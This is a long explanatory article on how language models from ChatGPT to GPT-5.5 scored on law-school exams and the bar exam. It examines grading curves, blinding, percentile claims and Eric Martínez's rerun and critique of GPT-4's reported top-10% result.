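The two schools' averages are similar, but they are not a reliable comparison of GPT-4 with ChatGPT because the professors, questions and classmates were different. Several of the Maryland courses, including Criminal Law, Property, and Law and Economics, also had no counterpart among the Minnesota exams. On the practice bar exam that Katz and his co-authors gave to both models, ChatGPT scored 49% and GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4-turbo's grades in the autumn went as low as a D, but that doesn't prove it was worse than GPT-4 either.

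Grades jumped with o3, a model that reasons before it answers. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* quotes the main findings. The professors set o3's "reasoning effort" (how much work it does before replying) to high and graded its answers on the same curve as their students. It received three A+s, and its lowest grade was a B.

The professors think o3 got that B, in Administrative Law, because its training data didn't include *Loper Bright*, the case in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. For forty years, *Chevron* had required courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and o3 answered as though it were still the law. The B+ in Secured Transactions was the professors' fault, because they had forgotten to give o3 an important part of the exam instructions.

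ChatGPT had lost points at Minnesota because it lacked information about the course, so on one exam they also tried giving o3 the professor's complete class notes, some 70,000 words. It did slightly worse than without them. One exam proves little, but the professors find the result plausible because a model's performance can decline when it is given more text. They planned to provide a short list of the course's cases and topics next time, which might work better.

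The grading in 2025 was not properly blind, which weakens the comparison with Minnesota. A professor who knows that a paper is o3's may be impressed by it or look for errors. For the following semester, the professors planned to have the registrar paste the AI's answers into the normal exam software so that they could grade "truly blindly" and find out whether they could spot the machine. The model would also make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes, as a hurried student does. It is unclear whether they did this in spring 2026, because TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* quotes them on the curve but not on blinding.

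### Did GPT-5.5 stand still?

For spring 2026 the professors used GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, at a higher reasoning setting than o3's. It got two A+s, and its lowest grade was a B+. TaxProf Blog prints the five grades in between as "three As" and "two As". A minus sign is almost certainly missing, so the table above assumes the last two were A−s.

The professors conclude that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and may have done worse. They say this could reflect a plateau, which would match results on other legal benchmarks, or could be noise in a small sample.

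The grades do not clearly show a decline from o3 to GPT-5.5. Seven of GPT-5.5's eight grades were in the A range, compared with five of eight for o3, and its worst grade was better. If an A+ counts as 4.33, o3 averaged 3.79 and GPT-5.5 about 3.92. The evidence for a decline is o3's extra A+ and the professors' view that o3 deserved better than its two lowest explained grades. Without those two grades, o3 averages 4.0, slightly above GPT-5.5.

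Of the two exclusions, only Secured Transactions seems fair, because the missing instructions were the experimenters' mistake. The administrative law grade should count, since a student who did not know that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* would lose marks too. With only Secured Transactions removed, o3 averages 3.86, a little below GPT-5.5. These differences amount to a grade step or two across eight exams, and a single professor's judgement on one essay can easily vary by that much. The results are compatible with a plateau, a modest improvement or a slight decline.

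The professors call GPT-5.5's performance good but far short of superhuman, and its five or more grades below A+ support that view. But the scale stops at A+, so on exams where a model already earns that grade, later models can't score higher even if their answers are better.

### What a curve makes comparable

A grade on a curve is good evidence only of how a model's paper compares with those of the people who took the same exam. The Minnesota study makes that comparison better than the early bar-exam study, which had to compare text-davinci-003 with average marks from other people on other questions. At Minnesota, ChatGPT and the students answered the same questions and the same professor graded them. The professor was supposed not to know which essays were ChatGPT's. Unlike ChatGPT, however, the students had attended the classes and worked under a time limit.

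Letter grades are not comparable between schools. Texas Law's *General Information* requires at least 15% of the grades in large first-year sections to be a B− or lower. At Minnesota, ChatGPT's Constitutional Law paper received a B although it ranked fifth from the bottom in a class of 40. Under the Texas rule, at least six papers in a class of that size would have to receive a B− or lower, so the same paper in the same position could not have received a B. Converting grades to ranks removes this problem but leaves a larger one, because the students differ from school to school.

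Results from different courses at the same school are not directly comparable either. In a class of 19, such as Employee Benefits, moving one place in the class ranking changes a percentile by more than five points, while in the Torts class of 75 it changes it by little more than one. Minnesota's elective courses also had a slightly looser curve than its required ones, and their students had chosen the subject.

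The important comparison in the Maryland series is between years, but the curve grades each model against that year's students. If students improve, a model has to improve too just to keep its grade, so part of an apparent plateau could be due to stronger students. Students, or at least their exam papers, may well be improving because students have AI too. Choi told Twin Cities Business, for its article *ChatGPT Took U of M Law School Exams. It Got a C+*, that students were "already using it" when his study came out. The effect on exam papers depends on whether a school allows AI in the exam and how well it enforces its rule, and nobody has measured it at Maryland.

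A team at ETH Zürich built a test called LEXam to compare models with one another, without students. According to The Faculty Lounge's *Another Paper on AI and Law School Performance* (2025), it contains 4,886 questions from 340 law exams in 116 courses, and 2,841 of them need a long written answer. That is too many for people to grade, so a language model compares each answer with one that a professor wrote. Nagl reports that this automatic grader agreed with three human experts well enough to pass a test of whether it could stand in for one of them. The standard was not very high, because the experts agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A LEXam score can show whether one model beats another on these questions, but not how either would rank in a law-school class.

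Maryland's professors could make both kinds of comparison with their own exams by giving an older and a newer model the same finals and grading both models' answers blind alongside the students'. The two models would then face the same questions, classmates and grader, so if the newer one still did no better, it would be much harder to blame the exam.

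## The whole bar exam, graded by the study's authors

Katz and colleagues announced *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz had tested only the multiple-choice half of the exam. This time they included the essays and drafting tasks, and Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo from the legal AI company Casetext joined them as co-authors. The team put GPT-4's total at 297 points out of 400, well above the highest pass mark then in force, Arizona's 273. A program marked the multiple-choice half, and two of the study's authors marked the written half.

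### A composite exam

The MBE questions came from NCBE's newer, full-length practice exam. Anyone can buy these official questions from past exams, but the researchers may not republish them. The written questions came from the real July 2022 exam, and many state bars post them online. The six essays covered evidence, contracts, corporations, trusts, civil procedure and real property. Besides the family-law memo, a second drafting task covered criminal law and legal ethics.

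No group of people ever took this combination of exam papers, so the study had to compare GPT-4 with general averages and published pass marks instead of ranking it against a group of candidates.

OpenAI checked whether the questions had been in GPT-4's training data. For each question, its program took three random strings of 50 characters and searched the data for an exact match. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the program found no matches for the bar exam. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that such a search can miss a question if the wording in the data is slightly different. The written questions are also less likely to have been in the data because most of it ends in September 2021, ten months before the exam they came from.

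### Strong in contracts, weak in torts

The researchers sent each MBE question in a separate prompt. In the sample they print, GPT-4 ranked its top three choices, as text-davinci-003 had done in December. They ran the MBE three times for each combination of prompt and settings and averaged all the runs.

| Subject | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (test version) | text-davinci-003 | Student average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
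| Contracts | 88.1% | 48.5% | 37.0% | 70% |
| Evidence | 85.2% | 49.8% | 45.7% | 65% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 81.1% | 46.3% | 49.8% | 71% |
| Real property | 79.7% | 67.8% | 52.9% | 65% |
| Constitutional law | 69.4% | 54.2% | 45.9% | 72% |
| Torts | 64.9% | 43.2% | 45.7% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 61.1% | 34.9% | 39.1% | 59% |
| All subjects | 75.7% | 49.2% | 45.1% | 68% |

GPT-4 scored 26.5 percentage points higher than ChatGPT, which the abstract calls a 26% increase. In relative terms, GPT-4 answered over 50% more questions correctly. Among older models, text-davinci-001 scored 34.2%, while babbage and curie scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Ada scored 8.5%, probably because it usually failed to return a readable answer letter.

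Katz and colleagues report that GPT-4 beat the average student in five of the seven subjects. With about 28 questions per subject, each question accounts for about 3.5 percentage points, so GPT-4's lead in civil procedure and its deficit in constitutional law each amount to less than one question. Its large leads in contracts, evidence, real property and criminal law are clear, as is its deficit in torts.

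Torts was also unusual because GPT-4 ranked the correct answer last of the four in about 15% of cases. When its first choice was wrong, its second was right only a quarter of the time, below the one-third expected from random ranking. The researchers say that GPT-4's second choice was a good guide in every subject except criminal law, but by their own figures torts seems to be an exception too. The torts rate is based on about ten missed questions, so it may mean little.

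GPT-4's overall score would be poor for a current model. The three general-purpose models in the 2026 Descrybe test all did much better, though on different questions.

### Essays, one question at a time

A bar essay gives the candidate about a page of facts and then several questions. In the evidence essay, a gang member is accused of attempted murder. His lawyer objects to a detective's expert testimony about gangs, to a photograph of the defendant's tattoo, which a former gang leader will explain, and to the victim's account of why the defendant shot him. The exam lists the three objections, and the candidate must say how the court should rule on each.

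Katz and his co-authors gave the models the facts with one objection at a time, lightly reworded to make it a complete question. They had tried various prompts and formats and found that both GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote more detailed answers this way. The models could write a full essay on each objection, while a candidate who follows the usual advice has six or seven minutes for each. Splitting the question revealed little about the law, because the exam itself names the objections. Having the issues named probably makes bar essays easier for a model than the Minnesota finals, where students had to find the issues themselves in a long story.

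Splitting the question into separate prompts may have hurt ChatGPT in one place. Its answer on the tattoo included a paragraph on the detective's expert testimony, and the graders faulted it for discussing irrelevant rules. But the facts it was given included the detective, and the question didn't indicate that a separate prompt would cover him. GPT-4 discussed only the tattoo under the same conditions.

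The drafting tasks needed more preparation. Each comes with a file of facts and a library of statutes and cases, and the candidate must use only that library, even where it contradicts real law. In the family-law task, the client, Walter Hixon, had remarried believing his first wife was dead, and had just learned that she was alive. His lawyer wants one memo on four questions, including which of two invented states' laws governs the annulment of the second marriage and where he should file. The researchers gave the model the file and library first and the instructions last, and ran it four times, once per question. GPT-4 began its first two answers with the same memo heading, so it was writing separate memos instead of the single one the task asks for. The last question, on where to file, depends on the answers to the others, which the model apparently was not given.

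| Written question | GPT-4 (out of 6) | ChatGPT (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Essay: evidence | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Essay: contracts | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Essay: corporations | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Essay: trusts | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Essay: civil procedure | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Essay: real property | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Essay average | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Drafting: family law | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Drafting: criminal law and ethics | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Drafting average | 4.2 | 2.8 |

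A 4 usually counts as a pass. By the authors' marks, GPT-4 passed six of the eight questions and ChatGPT passed none.

### What the models got wrong

ChatGPT's mistakes were easy to miss on a quick reading. Its answer about the detective was slightly longer than GPT-4's and reached the same conclusion. But the federal rule on expert testimony has four conditions, and ChatGPT listed only three, leaving out the requirement that the testimony help the jury understand the evidence. It also discussed a rule about unfair prejudice that was not needed to answer the question. The missing condition appears in ChatGPT's next answer, in the stray paragraph about the detective, so the model could evidently produce the full rule but did not do so where it would have earned marks.

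In the Hixon memo, ChatGPT chose the wrong state's law for the annulment and cited the wrong section of the Restatement, an influential summary of legal rules, for the test it applied. It also wrongly treated a court in the client's new state as having power over a house in the other state, even though the house's co-owner had no real connection with the new state. GPT-4 got all of these points right.

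GPT-4's three lowest-scoring answers contained definite errors of law. It had trouble working out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, and it misread a question about whether a federal court could still hear a case between citizens of different states after another party had joined. It also misapplied the rule against perpetuities, an old and notoriously difficult limit on how long an owner can control the future of their property. In fair defence of a passing grade, Katz and colleagues point out that human candidates struggle with some of these topics too, and that most people who pass make errors in their essays.

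The researchers expected GPT-4 to find the drafting tasks harder than the essays, because a model trained on real law might cite that law instead of the invented law in the library. Both models largely avoided this mistake, and GPT-4's average score was the same on both kinds of question.

The oldest model tested on the evidence essay, text-davinci-001, mostly repeated the question. Its answer on whether the detective's testimony was improper began by stating that the court should rule on the motion that the testimony was improper.

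### Two authors as graders

Two of the paper's four authors graded the answers. The paper identifies them only as a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions. They compared the models' answers with ones that real candidates wrote in the July 2022 exam, which state bars call representative good answers. The bars say these are neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. They show a grader what good work looks like, but not how to tell a 3 from a 4, which is the distinction that matters for a pass.

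The preprint and the journal version describe the grading a little differently. In the preprint, the two authors assigned "preliminary scores", and peers who received blinded samples independently rated them as high or higher. In the journal version, the two authors debated each mark and agreed on it together, leaning towards severity, and the peers received "selected samples". Neither version states how many peers there were, how many answers they read or what marks they gave.

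Blinding the peers would have helped, but less than hiding the model's essays among students' papers, as was done at Minnesota. The graders here apparently had no ordinary human answers to mark alongside the model's, and nothing in either version suggests that the two authors didn't know which model had written each essay. They also agreed on the marks together, so there is no way to tell how much their separate marks would have differed. Their intention to be severe may have offset or outweighed any bias in GPT-4's favour, but only a new blind grading could show that.

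The study's authors posted the models' written answers and their own marks online and urged readers to judge for themselves. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) later questioned the essay marks and the percentile.

### How the marks became 297

| Part | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MBE | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 84 | 60 |
| Drafting tasks | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 297 | 213 |

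The MBE points are an estimate because the conversion from percentage correct varies between exams. In the preprint, 62% correct corresponds to about 136 points. That figure and the two models' scores imply roughly one and a half points per percentage point.

The written points are simple proportions. For GPT-4's essays the calculation is

4.2 ÷ 6 × 120 = 84,

and for its drafting tasks

4.2 ÷ 6 × 80 = 56.

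ChatGPT's 60 and 37 come from 3.0 and 2.8 in the same way.

Bar examiners instead scale the written marks to the MBE scores of the same candidates, so a 4.2 is worth more in a group that averages 3.6 than in one that averages 4.5. In Case's example, the group's MBE scores average 140, with a standard deviation of 15. If its written marks average 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, GPT-4 is one standard deviation above the average. Its written score is then 155 out of 200, and its total is 312. If the marks average 4.5 instead, GPT-4 is half a standard deviation below the average, with a written score of about 132 and a total of about 290.

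These averages are invented, and the real ones would not solve the problem, because the two authors may have graded more strictly or more generously than state graders do. The simple proportion is at least reasonable near the pass mark, since it turns a 4 into 133 points out of 200, which is half of New York's pass mark.

GPT-4's pass is much more certain than its exact total. If the 157 points for the MBE are right, it needed 116 more to pass in Arizona, or an average written mark of about 3.5. Even if the authors had marked every written answer 0.7 too high, GPT-4 would still have passed everywhere. But the written marks did matter, because with ChatGPT's marks GPT-4 would have had 254 points and failed in every jurisdiction.

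### From 297 to "the top 10%"

OpenAI reported 298 points, one more than the preprint, which explains the difference in a footnote. Its total of 297 uses GPT-4's average over all MBE runs, while the best combination of prompt and settings would give 298 or higher. OpenAI does not say that it used the best combination, but this is the most likely explanation. The extra point represents one or two more correct answers out of 200.

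The two figures come from the same test. OpenAI itself ran most of the exams in its report but left the bar exam to Casetext and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and it thanks all four authors by name. Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper* describes the study as part of OpenAI's report. The launch claim therefore does not independently confirm the study.

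The bar score is also hard to compare with the other scores in OpenAI's table. For other multiple-choice tests, OpenAI gave GPT-4 worked examples and had it write an explanation before choosing a letter, but the bar exam was zero-shot. The table also lists 213 points for "GPT-3.5", a name that Katz and colleagues use for text-davinci-003, but that score is ChatGPT's. The study gives no total for text-davinci-003. OpenAI's contamination table lists the bar exam as having 400 questions, with GPT-4 scoring 74.5% on them. The exam has 208 questions, and the 74.5% is GPT-4's 298 points out of 400.

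The claim about GPT-4's percentile grew stronger as it was repeated. Another footnote in the preprint says that a chart from a recent exam, which it does not identify, would put GPT-4's score "approaching the 90th percentile". Strictly, that is just outside the top 10%. OpenAI's abstract puts GPT-4 "around the top 10%", and its introduction says that the score "falls in the top 10%". Stanford's announcement of the study by Katz and colleagues puts it in the 90th percentile. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the caution about the number but confused GPT-4 with ChatGPT, which had received a failing score in the study.

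### Early access and a product on sale

Nobody could have run this test in March 2023 without special access from OpenAI. The researchers had a preliminary version of GPT-4 before its release, and they write that early access imposed "temporary constraints" on their methods. They used an alpha version of ChatGPT for the MBE. The drafting tasks were 5,297 and 5,188 tokens long, which exceeded the public ChatGPT's limit of 4,096, so OpenAI supplied a version that could handle 8,193. ChatGPT's total of 213 therefore depends on at least one version that the public did not have.

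OpenAI's report makes it less certain which versions were tested. It dates the GPT-4 version used for multiple choice to 1 March 2023 and the non-final version used for written answers to 23 February. It also says that every GPT-3.5 result came from a standard version of ChatGPT. That does not fit the bar exam, so the dates may apply only to the exams OpenAI ran itself.

Casetext had a commercial interest in the result. It had recently launched a legal assistant called CoCounsel. LawSites' *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reports that the company confirmed at GPT-4's launch that CoCounsel ran on the new model. Arredondo was Casetext's co-founder and chief innovation officer as well as a fellow at CodeX. In Legal Tech Monitor's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023), he says he cannot stress enough how much better GPT-4 is than anything he had seen before.

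The paper discloses both Casetext authors' affiliations. Their interest could hardly have affected the MBE score, which a program calculated from an answer key. But marking the written answers required judgement, so it would have been better to use graders with no stake in GPT-4 or the paper.

### No new tests in the journal version

The journal version came out in April 2024, nine months after OpenAI opened GPT-4's API to all paying customers. The model tested is "a preliminary version of GPT-4" in the preprint's abstract but only "GPT-4" in the journal version's. A reader could easily conclude that the authors had repeated the tests on the released model.

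There is no sign that Katz and colleagues reran the exam for the journal version. Every score matches the preprint to the last decimal place, which would be very unlikely after new runs and new grading. The text still refers to "the alpha version of GPT-4 we used for this study". In the preprint, they had promised results from three simulated MBE exams and more experiments with prompts and settings once GPT-4 was generally available, but they report neither in the journal. They mainly added explanation, such as the account of OpenAI's contamination check and a fuller description of the grading.

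According to the journal version, "a same or significantly similar version" of GPT-4 is commercially available. The paper gives no score for the commercial version, so others would have to find out how similar it was to the tested one on this exam.

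## Checking the GPT-4 result

Eric Martínez, a doctoral student in cognitive science at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, later gave GPT-4 the same multiple-choice test and got almost the same score. He is better known for disputing the claim that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of candidates. When he posted his paper in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's launch, its abstract covered only the percentile. In the abstract of the journal version, from March 2024, he also reports the rerun and criticises how Katz and colleagues marked the written answers.

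A percentile can be wrong even when the score is right, so he accepted OpenAI's total of 298 points (158 for the MBE and 140 for the written parts) and asked how many test-takers score lower.

### A percentile without a source

NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE, and the states mostly publish only pass rates, because a pass is all a candidate needs for a licence. OpenAI therefore had no official table to use. In its technical report, OpenAI explains how it worked out the percentiles for a few other exams and cites official score distributions for the rest. Martínez checked those references and found nothing about the UBE. OpenAI nevertheless describes its percentiles as conservative in the report.

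He had other reasons to be suspicious. GPT-4 had gained about 80 percentile points over its predecessor on the bar exam, compared with 40 on the Law School Admission Test and 36 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants. Half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 had done much worse on other writing tests. It scored around the 54th percentile in GRE Writing, no better than its predecessor, and between the 8th and 22nd in AP English Literature, an exam for high-school students. These writing scores are weak evidence, since bar essays mostly test knowledge of legal rules, but they made the missing source more important.

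The percentile reported for GPT-4 most likely came from an Illinois chart. Before adopting the UBE in July 2019, the state gave a similar exam of its own and published a percentile for each score. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, which puts GPT-4's 297 or 298 at about the 89th. This fits the footnote in which Katz and colleagues cited a recent chart without identifying it. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) names the February 2019 chart as their benchmark.

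February is when many people who failed in July try again. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking the exam. Two years later, 62% of the state's first-time candidates passed in February, but only 35% of the repeaters did. On the Illinois charts, the middle candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July. The same score therefore earns a very different percentile depending on the group, as these figures from Martínez show:

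| UBE score | February candidates, Illinois 2019 | July candidates, Illinois 2018 | First-time candidates (estimate) | First-time candidates who passed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 58th | 37th | 31st | 0 |
| 280 | 73rd | 48th | 41st | 15th |
| 290 | 85th | 59th | 53rd | 31st |
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| 310 | 94th | 82nd | 74th | 62nd |
| 320 | 98th | 90th | 82nd | 74th |
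| 330 | 99th | 96th | 88th | 83rd |

GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile among the July candidates. July is also the more natural comparison because the essays and drafting tasks in the GPT-4 study came from a July exam.

### From 298 points to the 62nd percentile

The July group also includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally and score 16 points below first-timers on the MBE. Martínez wanted to leave them out so that nobody who failed and retook the exam would count twice. There was no chart for first-timers alone, so he constructed one by assuming that their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which requires only an average and a standard deviation.

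NCBE reports that first-time takers average 143.8 on the MBE. Bar examiners scale the written marks to the MBE, so he assumed the same average for the written half, which gives an average of 287.6 for the whole exam.

The standard deviation of the total was harder to find because nobody publishes it. He worked it out from New York, the state with the most candidates. Once the average, the pass mark and the share of people who fail are known, only one bell curve fits:

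standard deviation = (pass mark − average) ÷ z

Here z is the position of the pass mark, counted in standard deviations from the average, and any table of the normal distribution gives it for a known failure rate. The paper does not print the result, but its percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. With New York's pass mark of 266, that corresponds to a failure rate of about 27%, for which z is −0.61:

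(266 − 287.6) ÷ (−0.61) ≈ 35.

GPT-4's position then follows:

(298 − 287.6) ÷ 35 ≈ 0.30.

It scored 0.30 standard deviations above the average first-timer, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That is half a standard deviation below the average, so about 31% of first-timers drop out and 69% remain. Of the 62% who scored below GPT-4, 31% have gone, which leaves

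(62 − 31) ÷ 69 ≈ 45%.

GPT-4 was therefore slightly below the middle of the first-timers who passed. He made the same calculation for each half of the exam:

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | MBE (158) | Essays and drafting (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
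| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile among those who passed, instead of the 45th. In its table, the 48th corresponds to a score of 300. The number may also be left over from an earlier version of the calculation, which took the standard deviation from Illinois data. The preprint's abstract gives the 63rd percentile for first-timers and the 48th for those who passed, and a standard deviation of about 31 would produce exactly those figures. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* wrongly reported the 48th percentile as GPT-4's rank among all first-timers.

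### How far the assumptions matter

The standard deviation is the least certain input, because it combines a national average with one state's pass rate. If New York's first-timers are stronger or weaker than the country's, the estimate is off. This hardly affects GPT-4's percentile among all first-timers, because its score was so near the average. A standard deviation of 30 would put it at the 64th percentile and one of 40 at the 60th. Among those who passed, the same change would move it from the 49th percentile to the 41st.

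The standard deviation of 35 also seems too high. In Martínez's figures, a score of 150 on the MBE and a total of 300 are both at the 64th percentile, and other scores match in the same way. That would happen only if every candidate did equally well on both halves. Some people do better on essays and others on multiple choice, so totals vary less than these figures imply. If the correlation between the halves were 0.7 (a value chosen for illustration), the standard deviation would be between 32 and 33. GPT-4 would then be at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 47th of those who passed.

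The average has more influence, since each point near the middle of the curve changes the result by about one percentile. But a rough check supports it. If 23% of July candidates are repeaters who score 16 points lower on each half, the average for everyone in July is about 280. With a standard deviation of 35, GPT-4's 298 would be at the 69th percentile of that group, almost the same percentile as on the Illinois chart.

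The figure of 15% for the written half is much less reliable. To compare GPT-4's essays with those of people who passed, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270. But a high MBE score can make up for weak essays, so some people with lower written scores did pass, and GPT-4 wrote better essays than they did. Martínez calls the assumption behind this cutoff implausible, but expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out. They probably don't, because with the same illustrative correlation of 0.7, GPT-4's essays rise to about the 19th percentile of those who passed, while its MBE score stays at about the 70th.

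His "qualified attorneys" also include only people who passed at the first attempt. Many lawyers needed a second, and their passing scores are probably lower on average, so GPT-4 would rank somewhat higher among all newly qualified lawyers. Using New York's pass mark of 266 instead of 270 also moves GPT-4's total score from the 45th to the 48th percentile of those who passed.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Martínez said in a talk, reported by Alexander (2024) in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, that first-timers were the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile was meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, in which case the group should be those who passed. That seems right for a claim about lawyers, but OpenAI's claim was about "test takers", and the July group is a reasonable choice for that. The 68th percentile is therefore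 as defensible as the 62nd. The February figure is also accurate, as long as the reader knows that it compares GPT-4 with February candidates.

He raised another problem in the talk, which no choice of comparison group would solve. Candidates only need to pass the bar exam, so they have little reason to aim for 300 when 270 will do. He compared them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and don't train to run it faster. A percentile on such an exam compares GPT-4 with how well people did, which may be well below how well they could have done.

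### Fifty more runs of the multiple-choice exam

For the rerun, Martínez bought the official questions from an NCBE reseller, converted them to text and followed the published procedure. In the original study, GPT-4 took the exam 18 times, three times for each combination of two prompts and three temperatures. Both prompts told it to answer as if taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices, and one also asked for a justification with legal authority. Martínez added two temperatures and ran each combination five times, for a total of 50 runs.

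GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original. On a 200-question exam, the difference is a fifth of a question. The ten combinations of prompt and temperature ranged only from 75.0% to 76.6%:

| Prompt | Temperature 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 76.1% | 75.5% | 76.6% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Ranking with justification | 75.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 75.0% |

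He tested the differences with a statistical model that accounted for some questions being harder than others, and found no significant effect of temperature, the justification or who did the runs.

This is the best confirmation that any of the early bar-exam results received. It is also some evidence that the preliminary GPT-4 of March 2023 and the released one were about equally good at the MBE. Martínez does not name a dated version of the model, but he presumably used a released one, because Katz and his co-authors had needed early access from OpenAI for theirs. Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* wrongly reported that he had replicated a multiple-choice score of 297. That was the total for the whole exam, and he did not rerun the written half.

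The two original prompts were very similar, so their equal scores could not show whether prompts matter. Martínez tried two that were more extreme, running each five times at a temperature of 0.5. One contained only "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and its options. The other added several sample MBE questions, with answers and explanations, to the best of the earlier prompts.

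To get scaled scores, he multiplied the number of correct answers by 190 and divided by 200, then looked up the result on an unofficial conversion chart. For the 75.6% average, that means 151 correct answers, an adjusted mark of about 144 and a scaled score of 158. The three kinds of prompt compare as follows on the MBE alone:

| Prompt | Correct | Scaled score | July candidates | First-timers | First-timers who passed |
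|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 70.9% | 150 | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| Original prompts | 75.6% | 158 | 86th | 79th | 69th |
| With worked examples | 79.5% | 164 | 95th | 87th | 82nd |

The gap between the bare and richest prompts is 8.6 percentage points, or about 17 questions, far more than any change in temperature produced. The richest prompt differs from the bare one in its examples, explanations, answer template and mention of the bar exam. Martínez did not test these separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

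If the written score stays at 140, the three prompts give totals of 290, 298 and 304, which his method places at the 53rd, 62nd and 68th percentiles of first-timers. GPT-4's percentile therefore depends on the prompt. One can argue for the highest figure because people prepare for the bar by working through sample questions with explanations, and OpenAI gave GPT-4 worked examples for the other multiple-choice exams in its report. With worked examples, GPT-4 comes close to the top 10% of first-timers on the MBE, but not on the whole exam.

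Current models would very likely reach that level on the MBE. The general-purpose models in Descrybe's 2026 test each answered at least 88.5% of the bar questions correctly. At the rate in the table above, roughly 1.6 scaled points per percentage point, 88.5% would be a scaled score of about 179, at the 97th percentile of first-timers. The questions were different, so this is only a rough estimate.

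### Essay marks without a rubric

Martínez compared the study's method of marking GPT-4's essays with the way bar examiners work, and found three differences. He did not mark the essays again.

For each question, bar graders have a document from the question's drafters that sets out the issues and the intended analysis. For the essays, they also have guidelines on how to tell one grade from the next. Katz and colleagues report no rubric, and it is unclear what marks the "good" answers they used for comparison had received.

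Bar graders are also trained for the job, while the two authors who marked GPT-4's answers were qualified lawyers who report no experience of bar grading. Before they start, bar graders practise together on 30 essays of varying quality without knowing who wrote them. They rank the essays, then mark each one, and continue until different graders give similar essays the same mark. The two authors did not mark blind at first, and Martínez points out that the peers who later checked samples presumably had no rubric or bar-grading training either.

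None of this shows whether the marks were too high or too low. But a small error in either direction would affect the pass and the percentile very differently.

Martínez gives the example of a written score nine points lower. Nine points out of 200 is about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale used for each answer, so the average would fall from 4.2 to about 3.9. GPT-4's rank on the written half would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th, and it would be below the 5th percentile among those who passed. He does not give the effect on the whole exam, but by his method, the new total of 289 would be at the 52nd percentile of first-timers. If the authors had instead graded a quarter of a mark too strictly, the total would be 307, at the 71st percentile.

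GPT-4 passes in all these cases, and even with the bare prompt's MBE score it could lose 20 points and still reach 270. Its percentile is much more sensitive to small changes in score, because so many candidates score between 270 and 310 that a few points can move GPT-4 past a large number of them.

Martínez's own conclusions have the same weakness. He argues that essays resemble a lawyer's daily work more than multiple-choice questions do, and that GPT-4 is therefore less competent than people had thought, since its essays were at the 15th percentile of those who passed. But that figure relies on marks he considers unreliable. If they are too uncertain to support the 90th percentile, the same objection applies to his figure.

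His three objections also leave out the conversion from marks to points. Katz and colleagues reached 140 by simple proportion, but Martínez compared it with scores that examiners had scaled to a group of candidates. In the earlier invented examples, scaling gave GPT-4 a written score of 155 in a weaker group and about 132 in a stronger one, which would be at the 74th and 25th percentiles of first-timers. Without the marks of real candidates or a proper blind grading, nobody can tell whether GPT-4's essays were better or worse than the average candidate's.

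### The reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. They told Reuters in May 2023 that they considered the 90th percentile conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less during the pandemic. Katz and Bommarito agreed with Martínez that any percentile was hard to calculate without official score distributions.

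The first reason could justify a higher score, but not one high enough. By Martínez's method, the 90th percentile of first-timers begins at about 332 points. To reach that with its MBE score unchanged, GPT-4 would have needed an average of about 5.2 out of 6 on the written answers, and its best essay received a 5.0. Even against the Illinois July candidates, it would have needed 320 points, which requires an average of nearly 4.9. Two graders who were only somewhat severe are unlikely to have taken off that much.

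The pandemic does not explain the choice of February either, since the July 2018 chart also predates it. If later candidates were weaker, their MBE scores should be lower, and the average Martínez used for first-timers comes from a 2022 publication. Reuters reports no answer from the two researchers to his main objection, that most February candidates are retaking an exam they failed.

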